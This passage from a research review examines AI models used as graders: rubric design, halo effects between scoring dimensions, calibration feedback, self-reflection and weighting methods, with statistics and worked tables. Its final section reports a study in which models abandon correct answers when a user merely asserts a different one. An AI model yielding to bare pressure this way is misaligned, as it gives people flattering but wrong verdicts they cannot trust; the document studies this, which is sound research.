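| Descriptions of structured data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

The conversion alone accounts for between a third and just over half of the improvement. Because it used only one score per text, it mostly corrected how harshly the grader scored and how it used the scale. In effect, the human-scored examples established what each score meant, which the written descriptions had not made clear.

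The remaining improvement is harder to interpret. The statistical model received only a final score for the plain prompt, but for Rulers it received separate scores for several qualities, along with signs of uncertainty. With Rulers, it could therefore also learn how much weight human raters give each quality. Hong and colleagues removed the fixed checklist, the quotations and the final adjustment of the scale one at a time, but kept the learned weighting in every version. On the argumentative essays, each removal lowered agreement by less than the standard error of the reduced version's result. The experiment therefore supports the whole system better than it supports any one part.

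Rulers can't repair a poor rubric, because any vague or missing criteria carry over into the checklist. It also wasn't always the best method. When the small Llama 3.1 model graded summaries, Rulers' agreement was 0.206, compared with 0.259 for a simpler checklist method with no conversion step.

### A plain rubric against more elaborate methods

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared putting a whole rubric in one prompt with more complex grading methods. Five models graded four sets of texts with expert scores: 235 school essays, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, a set of responses to harmful requests, and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA. Every method started from the same written rubric. The more complex ones graded the text in parts, had a model rewrite the rubric, or used software to optimize the prompt on artificial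 examples. The table shows GPT-4.1's average error against the expert scores, adjusted for the length of each scale. Lower is better.

| Texts | Original rubric | Graded in parts | Rewritten rubric | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
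| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

The original rubric was best or close to best on all four. On the harmful requests, the rewritten rubric more than quadrupled the error, and four of the five models had almost identical errors of 0.436 or 0.437. Such different models are unlikely to have nearly the same error by chance, so the new wording may have pushed most responses toward the same score. The model that rewrote the rubric had the original text and sample questions, but no expert scores. Zhang, Gao and colleagues used human scores for their rewriting, which may be why theirs helped.

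Grading in parts helped some weaker models on the biology answers, where each rubric lists up to 22 points that an answer should contain. Checking one point at a time cut the error from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 0.175 to 0.148 for GPT-4o mini, but increased it slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These rubrics consist largely of facts about the right answer, which a grader can look for separately. The essay rubric defines good writing and describes six scores. Splitting it into weighted sub-criteria made all five models less accurate, though GPT-4.1 only barely.

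In the RAND study, Dev and colleagues compared their models with weaker graders that used the same rubric, so the headline reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points reflects the choice of model. The study had no condition without a rubric, so it does not measure the benefit of having one. Average error is also a weak test of whether a grader can tell better essays from worse ones, since a grader that gave every essay a middling score might do fairly well on it.

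Dev and colleagues also gave the rubrics to people without expert training. On the essays, GPT-4.1's average error was 3 percentage points lower than that of three administrative assistants. On the biology answers, its average error was 1.5 points lower than that of three research assistants, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With only three people in each group, this is a pilot, but it suggests that people without expert training, like models, still give scores that differ from the experts' when they use a written rubric.

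## Whether separate rubric dimensions stay separate

The criteria that Yamauchi and colleagues tested brought a grader's overall scores closer to human ones. A rubric with several dimensions is also meant to measure each quality separately, so that someone who cares only about originality can read that score and ignore the rest. But if a derivative plot gets a 4 for originality because its prose is polished, that score is partly a second score for style. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling their grader to keep the dimensions orthogonal.

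### Real correlation and halo

Scores on different dimensions usually rise and fall together, and often they should. Students who argue well also tend to have large vocabularies, so an accurate grader's scores for argument and vocabulary will be correlated. Halo is the extra correlation that the grader adds. Low correlation alone doesn't show that a grader is good, because scores assigned independently at random would also be uncorrelated.

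The cleanest way to detect halo is to change one quality of a text and keep the others fixed. If someone adds grammatical errors to a summary without changing its facts, the score for grammar should fall and the score for factual accuracy should not. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that language models confuse such criteria. For *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, they designed 18 kinds of targeted damage, based on a classification of 11 aspects of quality, and had people check the effects.

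Some of the spill-over occurs because, when a model gives several scores in one reply, the earlier scores become part of the text it uses to produce the later ones. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) calls this anchoring. Summaries with an earlier score above 5 got much higher scores on the next quality than summaries with an earlier score of exactly 5, and the researchers judged the effect large enough to harm the grader's performance. They also changed the position of coherence in the list of four qualities and concluded that the scores before it influenced its score.

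Longer rubrics create more opportunities for one criterion to influence another, since four dimensions form 6 pairs and ten form 45. Chen and colleagues report an argument that listing criteria unavoidably makes them interfere with one another, and that the interference grows with the length of the list.

In most studies, researchers have only the scores and can't alter the texts. They can predict each score with a model from educational measurement that separates a text's quality from the grader's severity. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. In this invented example, the model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument on each of four essays, and the table shows two graders' residuals.

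| Essay | Grader A, grammar | Grader A, argument | Grader B, grammar | Grader B, argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40 | +40 | +40 | −40 |
| 2 | −40 | −40 | −40 | +40 |
| 3 | +40 | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| 4 | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |

Every score from both graders is 40 points away from its predicted value. Grader A's residuals on the two dimensions have a correlation of 1, as if it formed one impression of each essay and used it for both scores, while Grader B's have a correlation of 0.

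A residual correlation is an imperfect measure of halo. It can overstate halo, because grammar and vocabulary may have something in common beyond general quality, which would make even an accurate grader's residuals correlate. It can also understate halo, because the model estimates an essay's quality from all the graders' scores. It therefore counts any halo they all share as quality, and that halo doesn't appear in the residuals.

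### An audit of twelve essay graders

Sunkavalli measured halo this way in the study of Portuguese essays, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Each grader scored five competencies from 0 to 200 in a single reply. The average ordinary correlation between competencies ranged from .48 to .79 across graders. The residual correlation was much lower, averaging .264 and ranging from .15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Most of the ordinary correlation therefore reflected the essays' overall quality, but some correlation between competencies remained for every grader after accounting for it.

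A grader's agreement with humans was a poor indicator of its halo effect. Nova 2 Lite and Llama 4 Maverick had residual correlations of .49 and .16, yet their total scores correlated similarly with the human totals, at .50 and .53. Someone using only the totals might never notice the difference, but Nova's scores would be much less useful to a student deciding whether to work on grammar or argument.

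It is unclear whether language models show more halo than people. The original plan was to compare the graders with trained raters of English essays, whose residual correlations averaged .148. The models' mean was .116 higher, just over the margin of .10 set in advance. But the human average combined two very different groups, with residual correlations between .00 and .07 for the raters of one set of essays and .26 for the raters of the other. In addition, the models graded Portuguese essays with a different rubric.

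Sunkavalli then had 11 of the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed.

| English essays | Models, range | Models, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No model showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli treats this matched check as replacing the first comparison but considers the question open, partly because the check was added after the first result was known.

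The matched check may make the human raters look worse than they are. Their residual correlations were between .00 and .26 when the statistical model included only humans, and between .36 and .59 when it included the language models too, even though the humans' scores were the same. A likely explanation is that eleven language models outnumber two people, so the estimate of an essay's quality moves toward the scores the language models have in common. A person who rates a whole essay higher or lower than that then has large residuals in the same direction on every trait, which looks like halo.

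The graders could write no more than 100 tokens, so they gave their scores without reasoning first. This audit did not test whether analyzing each competency before scoring would reduce halo.

### Five criteria that behaved like two or three

Human experts' scores on different criteria overlap even when a rubric is designed to keep its criteria separate. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former management consultants graded 210 reports by AI research agents. An experienced consultant had revised the rubric so that its criteria would not overlap, leaving five, each scored from 0 to 3: data integrity, analytical rigor, relevance, execution, and format.

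Correlations between the rubric's five dimensions ranged from 0.45 (data integrity and format) to 0.74 (data integrity and execution), with a mean of 0.60. Asthana and colleagues suggest that the rubric measures two or three underlying qualities rather than five, though they have not yet run the formal factor analysis that would test this.

Much of the overlap is probably real. A wrong figure in a report damages both its data and its calculations. The o3 agent also received 35 zeros, all on seven reports, so each of those reports must have scored zero on all five criteria. A few such failures raise every correlation in the table, even without a halo effect. Because only one expert scored each report, the data can't show how much a halo effect also contributed.

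*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an older study, applied factor analysis to GPT-4o's ratings of chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, style, safety and conciseness. Three factors explained about 64% of the variation in the scores. Correctness, completeness and style all depended mainly on the same factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81, while safety was nearly unrelated to the rest. The loadings imply a correlation of about 0.9 between completeness and style, and 0.8 between correctness and style. Better chatbots may write answers that are both more correct and better styled, but with correlations this high, the style score can add little information beyond the other two.

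### What correlated dimensions are worth

A short calculation shows how much is lost. Take k scores, each with a variance of 1, and let every pair have a correlation of r. Their average has a variance of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n independent scores would have a variance of 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent scores that would be worth the same:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

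Four dimensions with a correlation (r) of 0.6 between each pair are equivalent to 4 / 2.8, or about 1.4, independent dimensions. Adding more dimensions with the same correlation raises this number only slightly, to 1.5 with five and 1.6 with ten. It can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

Researchers also use this formula for panels of graders, with r as the correlation between the graders' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.391, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *RoPoLL* (2026) uses the limit of 1/r to explain why a panel gains little beyond about three members.

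The formula treats every pair of dimensions as equally correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a second version, based on the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, that allows for uneven correlations. It equals k² divided by the sum of the matrix's squared entries, including the 1s on the diagonal. The consulting rubric's five criteria come to 1.5 by the first formula and 2.0 by the second. The second result is closer to the two or three qualities that Asthana and colleagues suggest.

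A low number is a problem for panels because correlated errors don't cancel out. Whether it is a problem for rubric dimensions depends on where the correlation comes from. If the qualities being scored really do occur together, and that explains all of the correlation, the scores may be accurate. The low number then means only that a user learns little more from four scores than from one or two.

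Someone who wants the originality score alone needs a different figure, the share of its variation that the other dimensions could predict:

R² = (k − 1)r² / (1 + (k − 2)r)

With four dimensions and a correlation of 0.6 between each pair, about half (0.49) of the variance in the originality score can be predicted from the other three scores. The rest is specific to the originality score, but it includes the grader's random error.

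### Scoring one criterion at a time

If earlier scores influence later ones, an obvious remedy is to ask for each score in a separate call. Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive models on 125 of the Portuguese essays. The median residual correlation fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six models improved. By the formula above, the grader-specific part of the five scores was worth 3.0 independent scores, up from 2.2. The remaining .16 can't come from seeing the other scores, but the grader still reads the whole essay each time, so a general impression can affect every score. Some competencies may also be related.

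Less halo should make a profile of strengths and weaknesses more informative, but the individual scores may not be more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested accuracy directly in September 2026. Three models judged the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs from nine human-labeled datasets. Each model did this twice, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one request. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the grader had the whole rubric at once, and the extra cost of separate requests.

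| Grader | All nine sets | Without the learners' essays | Cost of separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1.82 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | −0.7 | 1.79 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | +1.2 | 1.23 times |

Separate requests did not generally improve accuracy. In the 27 comparisons (three models on nine sets), the whole rubric was more accurate in 13, separate requests were more accurate in 11, and 3 were ties. Only two differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both were gains of about 6 points from the whole rubric, for Luna and Gemini on essays by learners of English. Without those essays, none of the overall differences in the table was distinguishable from zero.

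Part of the accuracy gain on the essays probably came from less severe grading. Both models scored the essays far too low, and giving the models the whole rubric reduced the gap with the human scores from 1.28 to 1.05 levels for Luna and from 0.77 to 0.67 for Gemini. Accuracy here counts exact matches with the human score, so a less severe grader can be more accurate without ranking the essays any better.

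Luna's results on individual traits also leave open the possibility that halo helped. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 7.8% to 19.4% on phraseology, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. We would expect this if scores on different traits moved closer together, making the least accurate ones more accurate and pulling the most accurate one away from the human scores. This is only a guess, because the researchers measured accuracy rather than halo.

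Many verdicts changed between the two methods (24.3% of Luna's, for example), but much of this was due to chance. When the researchers sent Luna the same whole-rubric requests again for a tenth of the texts, 13.8% of its verdicts changed.

Separate requests cost up to twice as much, even though there were 4.9 times as many of them, because much of a grader's cost comes from the reasoning and explanations it writes, and it has to write those for every criterion in either case. Halving the halo may be worth the extra cost to someone who needs a reliable profile, but these results give little reason to pay it if only accurate verdicts on average are needed.

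### Removing and reweighting overlapping criteria

When a grader adds up its verdicts on a checklist, overlapping criteria count the same quality more than once. Suppose a grader scores the library umbrella service on whether it is rare, unusual, and cheap to run, with equal weights. Rarity then gets two-thirds of the total weight because two of the three criteria measure it.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, deal with this in three steps:

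1. A model proposes yes-or-no criteria after reading the question and eight sample answers.
2. It splits any criterion that more than two of the samples meet, since such a criterion does little to separate them. It also removes criteria that repeat others, or that favor a weak model's answers over a strong one's. The cycle stops after 15 rejected proposals.
3. The method sets weights that reduce the influence of criteria whose verdicts tend to coincide.

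The weights come from a limit on how often the combined verdict can be wrong. If w is the list of weights, μ the accuracy advantage of each criterion over guessing, and Σ the table of variances and covariances of the criteria's errors, the limit falls as this ratio rises:

(w · μ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Finding the best weights would require human preferences to estimate μ. Shen and colleagues avoid this by whitening, which multiplies equal weights by Σ^(−1/2), estimated from unlabeled answers. In the umbrella example, suppose the verdicts on "rare" and "unusual" have a correlation of 0.9, cost is uncorrelated with both, and all three have a variance of 1. "Rare" and "unusual" then get a weight of 0.73 each, and cost gets 1. The two criteria's combined share of the total weight falls from 67% to 59%, so whitening reduces the double counting of rarity but doesn't remove it.

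The table shows how often, in percent, the grader chose the better of two answers. PPE is a collection of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Rubric and weights | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Model's rubric, written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
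| Refined rubric, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Refined rubric, weights chosen by the model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Refined rubric, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

These are gains in discrimination, and most of GPT-4o's 17.7-point gain on JudgeBench came from better criteria. Whitening gained 3.3 points over equal weights but only 0.9 over the weights the model chose, or about three of the 350 pairs. The advantage over equal weights is unlikely to be due to chance, since it appears in all four columns, at 2.5 to 3.7 points. The comparison doesn't show how much removing repeated criteria contributed, because every refined rubric both splits criteria and removes repeated ones.

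Whitening made more difference when the rubric was longer. When the limit on rejected proposals was raised from 15 to 20, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened weights. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that later proposals overlap more with earlier ones.

The method does not identify why two criteria coincide. They may repeat each other, or both may track the quality that matters most, in which case reducing their weight discards useful evidence. Some criteria also logically depend on others. For example, an answer can meet the criterion "The dose is safe for a child" only if it gives a dose. Chen and colleagues point out that a simple weighted sum ignores such prerequisites and can give undeserved credit.

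### Learning the combination from human scores

If human scores are available, they can be used to decide how much each dimension should count. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer nine questions about information-seeking conversations with an assistant, covering qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. They then trained a small neural network to predict each human judge's ratings from these probabilities, with some parameters shared by all judges and others specific to each one.

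The network predicted users' overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4 with a typical error (root mean square) below 0.5, half that of the uncalibrated baseline. The dimensions don't have to be independent for this to work. If the model's originality scores rise with fluency more than human scores do, a network trained on human originality scores could learn to subtract the excess.

However, the size of the improvement is weak evidence that halo decreased. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* notes that a layer like this would correct any constant gap between the grader's scores and human ones, so part of the drop in error may come from correcting severity, as it did for Hong and colleagues. Separating that effect from a reduction in halo would require a baseline that corrects the scale but leaves the dimensions alone.

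### Telling the grader to keep dimensions apart

Telling the grader to judge each criterion independently is common and takes almost no extra work compared with these remedies. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, includes the sentence "Evaluate this criterion independently" in its default prompt for yes-or-no criteria. That prompt presents only one criterion, so any benefit from the sentence would be hard to distinguish from the benefit of grading each criterion in a separate call.

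None of these experiments shows that the instruction affects halo. Lu and colleagues report no scores from prompts without it. Sunkavalli varied the number of calls instead, and Shen and colleagues varied the criteria and their weights. Anchoring is also some reason to doubt that a one-sentence instruction would be enough, because the earlier scores stay in the reply.

A direct test would take little effort. Researchers could have the same model score the same essays with and without the sentence telling it to keep its scores apart, both in one reply and in separate calls, and compare the residual correlations. They would also need human scores for each dimension, because a model given that sentence might just spread its scores arbitrarily.

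## What happens when a grader revises its score

Some systems ask a grader for a second score after it has reflected, received feedback or read an objection. In this example, experts and a grader score four ideas for originality from 1 to 10. Someone then tells the grader that it is too generous, and the grader lowers every score by one point.

| Idea | Experts | Grader | Grader, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
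| A | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The revision eliminates the average gap between the grader's scores and the experts'. It also cuts the average size of the errors from 2 points to 1.5, and two scores now match the experts' exactly, up from none. But the correlation with the experts' scores is still about −0.55, and the grader still scores the least original idea above the most original one.

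Four kinds of message can trigger a revision, and they give the grader different information:

- A request for unaided reflection adds nothing to what the grader already had.
- A reminder of context, such as a conference's acceptance rate, is the same for every text.
- Feedback from expert labels describes how the grader's earlier scores differed from the experts'.
- A challenge from a user concerns one verdict, and may or may not contain a good argument.

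A message that is the same for every text contains no information about which texts are better. It might still improve the ranking by making the grader read more carefully, but its most direct effect is on how harshly the grader scores.

### Feedback from expert labels

In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) tested feedback from expert labels on a yes-or-no task, in which the grader decides whether each step in a written solution to a mathematics problem is sound. The steps come from PRM800K, a collection in which people marked each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. Neutral and incorrect steps both count as unsound here. The main grader was GPT-5-mini, though an appendix lists the exact version as GPT-5.4 mini.

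The method has four stages:

1. Experts label a sample of steps that the grader has already rated, and the method calculates the average gap, δ = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ). Here ŷᵢ is 1 if the grader rated step i sound and 0 if it didn't, and yᵢ is the same for the experts. A negative δ means that the grader is too strict. The method also calculates the gap for six types of step, and checks whether it changes over the course of a solution.
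2. If the overall gap is larger than both 2 percentage points and twice its standard error, the method adds the results to the grading prompt in plain words. One sentence reads, "You predict 83.1% of steps correct, but the true rate is 91.3%".
3. The grader rates a separate set of steps again with the longer prompt.
4. The method compares the gaps before and after on a fresh batch of labelled steps, and keeps the new ratings only if the gap has shrunk.

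The table shows GPT-5-mini's results on 1,000 steps, of which the experts considered 916 sound and 84 unsound.

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from the experts' share of sound steps | 7.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Sound steps wrongly flagged as unsound | 144 | 76 |
| Unsound steps caught | 18 | 17 |
| Accuracy | 79.0% | 85.7% |
| F1 for unsound steps | 0.146 | 0.192 |
| Accuracy on 84 sound and 84 unsound steps | 57.1% | 58.3% |

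Murugaboopathy and colleagues calculated the feedback for these results from all 594,690 labelled steps in their data. Feedback from 1,000 labelled steps gave most of the gain, raising accuracy to 84.3%. A second round added about a point, and further rounds added nothing.

The amount of detail in the feedback made little difference. Averaged over four runs, accuracy was 85.3% when the grader received only its overall gap, 84.4% when it received only its gaps by type of step, and 84.1% when it received all the feedback. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. If one sentence about overall strictness works as well as the full feedback, the feedback probably mainly changes how strict the grader is.

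A general correction also doesn't fix every error. Before feedback, GPT-5-mini was 2.7 points too lenient in the first fifth of a solution and 32.2 points too strict in the last fifth. On a test set drawn only from the second half of solutions, feedback cut the gap from 18.4 points to 8.5. Sunkavalli's essay graders posed a similar problem because their severity varied with essay quality.

### Why F1 rose and discrimination did not

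After feedback, the grader's F1 for unsound steps rose because it raised 68 fewer false alarms, although it also caught one fewer unsound step. Before feedback, 18 of its 162 flags were right (11%), and afterwards 17 of 93 were (18%).

Sound steps outnumber unsound ones by eleven to one in this set, so false alarms account for most of the errors, and removing them raises accuracy and F1 considerably. The balanced set of 84 sound and 84 unsound steps has few false alarms to remove. The grader still misses four unsound steps in five, and accuracy hardly changes. Murugaboopathy and colleagues conclude that feedback makes the grader less strict without making it better at separating sound steps from unsound ones.

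This fits a simple picture in which the grader doubts every step to some degree and flags a step when its doubt exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold removes the weakest flags first. If doubt is even slightly related to real errors, the remaining flags are right more often, although the grader is no better at judging any particular step.

An automatic correction loses information that rereading preserved, because a yes-or-no rating doesn't record how doubtful the grader was. When Murugaboopathy and colleagues adjusted the overall share of sound ratings without having the grader reread the steps, accuracy rose to 84.6%, but only 7 of the 84 unsound steps were still flagged.

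The balanced test is too small to rule out a modest gain in discrimination. Its reported figures imply that before feedback the grader wrongly flagged only 6 of the 84 sound steps, compared with about 13 expected from the full set, so it had unusually little room to improve. On all 1,000 steps, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on sound and unsound steps) rose from 52.9% to 56.0%, a gain that six more missed unsound steps would have erased.

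Overall accuracy can't settle the question, because calling every step sound would score 91.6%, well above GPT-5-mini's 85.7%.

The expert labels contain more information than the feedback, which reduces them to a few averages. Training can use every labelled step as an example of sound or unsound work. Murugaboopathy and colleagues also trained small Qwen3.5 models for the task on 1,000 labelled steps. The model with 2 billion parameters caught 50 of the 84 unsound steps. It raised many more false alarms than GPT-5-mini, but its balanced accuracy was higher.

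### When the grader was already about right

Feedback meant for a strict grader can make a well-calibrated one worse. Murugaboopathy and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini's feedback to another model, GLM-5.2, which was only 1.4 points too strict. GLM-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 87.5%, but its calibration gap grew to 2.3 points. On a set of school mathematics problems, feedback lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 94.6% to 92.4%.

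The largest changes came on Mind2Web, a collection of actions on websites. In one version of the test, feedback raised accuracy from 10.8% to 97.4% and cut the gap from 89.2 points to 2.6. Accuracy and gap add up to 100 both before and after feedback, so all the errors were in the same direction. A test with very few wrong actions would produce this pattern, and a grader could score almost perfectly on such a test by approving everything.

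The second version balanced right and wrong actions. Feedback widened the gap between the grader's average and the correct average from 0.4 points to 38.6, even though accuracy rose from 50.8% to 61.0%.

The method's safeguards against over-correction depend only on the average gap. They would have prevented this revision, which improved accuracy by 10 points, because the initial gap was too small to justify feedback. They would have allowed the revision in the opening example, even though it left the ranking as bad as before.

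### A reminder of the acceptance rate

Telling a grader that 91.3% of steps are sound is much like telling it that a conference accepts 30% of papers, since both figures indicate the share of items that should pass. The results with GPT-5-mini suggest that such a figure can correct a grader that is too harsh, under two conditions.

The stated rate has to match the actual rate in the texts being graded. The stated 91.3% was very close to the 91.6% in the test set, but the 30% that Lu and colleagues gave Claude did not match their set of papers, which was evenly split.

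The grader also needs its own approval rate to work out which way to revise its scores and by how much. GPT-5-mini received this figure, which was 83.1% of steps, but Claude received only the acceptance rate.

### A grader's account of its own mistakes

One could ask a grader to explain where it goes wrong instead of calculating it. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, study whether models can answer questions about their own behavior, such as whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. In an appendix, they test whether a grader's description of its own behavior helps someone improve its rubric.

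The grader scored chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Claude Opus 4.6 then revised the rubric over five rounds, with ten scored examples in each. In one condition, Opus received the grader's scores alongside the human labels. In the other, it received the number of correct scores and the grader's written account of how it decided, but not the examples.

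Zeng and colleagues started with a bad rubric so that there would be something to fix. It required both thoroughness and brevity, and it used the same helpfulness criteria for each of the five qualities the grader was supposed to score.

For every grader without special training, including three Claude models, the self-reports led to larger errors on new examples than the human labels did. According to Zeng and colleagues, these graders' self-reports pointed to rubric conflicts that were not affecting their scores, so Opus fixed the wrong problems.

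They then tested graders trained to predict their own behavior. In each of three families of open-weight models, the best trained version did better with self-reports than with labels. However, they trained 13 versions per family and defined the best as the one where self-reports had the largest advantage. With that many versions, at least one might favor self-reports by chance. The evidence is stronger for GPT-OSS-20B, where the average over all 13 versions also favored self-reports.

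The table shows the average squared error for verbosity in one illustrative run with GPT-OSS-20B. Lower is better.

| Grader | Opus received labels | Opus received self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.427 | 0.813 |
| Trained to predict its own output | 2.800 | 0.613 |

Error was lowest with the untrained grader and the human labels. With the trained grader and labels, Opus never settled on a definition of the verbosity scale, and its final rubric was for scoring overall quality. The trained grader's self-reports were more useful because they described a few simple scoring patterns, such as giving a 3 or 4 to anything longer than three sentences, and Opus could write a rule against each.

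Some of the improvement may again come from a change in how harshly the grader scores. Most of the human labels in the transcripts are 2s, and in both self-report runs Opus told the grader to give a 2 unless it had a clear reason not to. That instruction would reduce the squared error even if the grader could not distinguish a wordy answer from a concise one.

The self-reports also depended on expert labels, because the grader wrote them after being shown which of its scores were correct. The experiment therefore compares two ways of passing on information from labels, and doesn't show what a grader could work out about its errors without them.

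### When unaided reflection helps

Reflection can correct a wrong verdict, but it can also spoil a right one. Suppose that a grader is right in a share a of cases. Revision corrects a share c of its wrong verdicts and spoils a share m of its right ones. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − a)c − am

Revision helps only if (1 − a)c > am, or equivalently a < c / (c + m), where a is the grader's initial accuracy, c is the share of wrong verdicts it corrects, and m is the share of right verdicts it makes wrong. A more accurate grader has fewer errors to correct and more right verdicts to lose.

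Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured both rates on questions with known answers, not on grading. They sorted answers from different models into right and wrong, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise them with Chain-of-Verification, the self-questioning method described earlier. It corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and changed 7.5% of the right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision stops helping once initial accuracy reaches about 84%.

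The last two columns of the table are calculated from the condition above. The calculation assumes that Claude would revise its own answers at the rates Tie and colleagues report.

| Questions | Claude's initial accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy | Net change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science) | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | 79.6% | +18.8 |
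| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81.8% | +0.2 |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88.6% | +0.2 |

On HotpotQA, reflection corrected more than half of the wrong answers and made one in fifteen right answers wrong, but the net gain is almost zero because Claude started with few errors. RARR, which also looks up outside evidence, made fewer right answers wrong and, by the same calculation, would add 5.7 points on AQUA and 2.0 on HotpotQA.

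Results also depend on the method of reflection. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on all six question sets that Tie and colleagues used. Another method, Reflexion, lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of the six without outside tools, but raised it on all six with them. Models trained to reason at length gained little from further correction. Some of the improvement on GPQA may have come from answering in a usable format, since the average initial accuracy was 18.6% and guessing would score 25% on the usual four-option version.

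The condition also applies to grading, as long as each verdict is simply right or wrong. In the experiment with GPT-5-mini, the grader initially rated about 75.9% of the calculation steps correctly. After feedback, it corrected 59.3% of its errors on those steps and, judging by the final accuracy of 86.3%, changed about 5% of its correct ratings to wrong ones. At those rates, the break-even point is an initial accuracy of about 92%, so the revision was clearly worthwhile by this measure, although greater leniency could account for most of the gain.

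Applying the same condition to pairwise verdicts tests whether revision improves discrimination. Taking a point off every score changes none of these verdicts, so c and m are both zero and the revision gets no credit. A revision that sorts the texts better would correct more verdicts than it makes wrong.

### When a user disputes the verdict

A user who disagrees with a grade may give a good reason to change it or may just insist. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how models respond to both, using multiple-choice questions about logic, medicine, common sense and academic subjects.

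They first had eight models answer the questions with step-by-step reasoning. For each model, they then selected questions that another model had answered differently, so that the first model was right on about half and the other model was right on the rest. They showed the first model the other answer either as a user's follow-up to its own or side by side with its own in a new prompt, where it had to judge which was more accurate.

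Seven of the eight models switched more often after a follow-up than when they saw both answers side by side, even though the reasoning for the other answer was identical. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, which switched in 86.0% of cases after a follow-up and 56.5% side by side. GPT-4o mini was the exception, switching in 37.6% of cases after a follow-up and 46.1% side by side.

Kim and Khashabi also shortened the reasoning and tried more casual objections. The table shows averages over the eight models, with break-even points calculated from the same condition as before.

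| How the model encountered the other answer | Switched when initially wrong | Switched when initially right | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning | 55.7% | 31.1% | 64% |
| Follow-up, full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 59% |
| Follow-up, half the reasoning removed | 51.9% | 34.3% | 60% |
| Follow-up, answer only | 31.7% | 16.4% | 66% |
| "Are you sure?" and the answer | 64.5% | 42.5% | 60% |
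| Brief criticism of one point | 58.8% | 38.1% | 61% |
| "The answer should be" and the answer | 92.9% | 75.7% | 55% |

Moving the same argument into a follow-up made models 11 points more likely to give up a wrong answer and 14 points more likely to give up a right one. They switched answers more often, but they were no better at switching only when the first answer was wrong.

Users persuaded the models most often by simply stating what the answer should be, which worked in 84.5% of cases, compared with 56.1% for a complete argument. These bare assertions corrected nearly all of the models' wrong answers but also made them abandon three-quarters of their right ones.

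The quality of the argument had some effect. In every condition, the models were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Kim and Khashabi also had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the reasoning in 319 cases on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher than the original reasoning when the model changed its answer, and 2.6 points lower when the model kept it.

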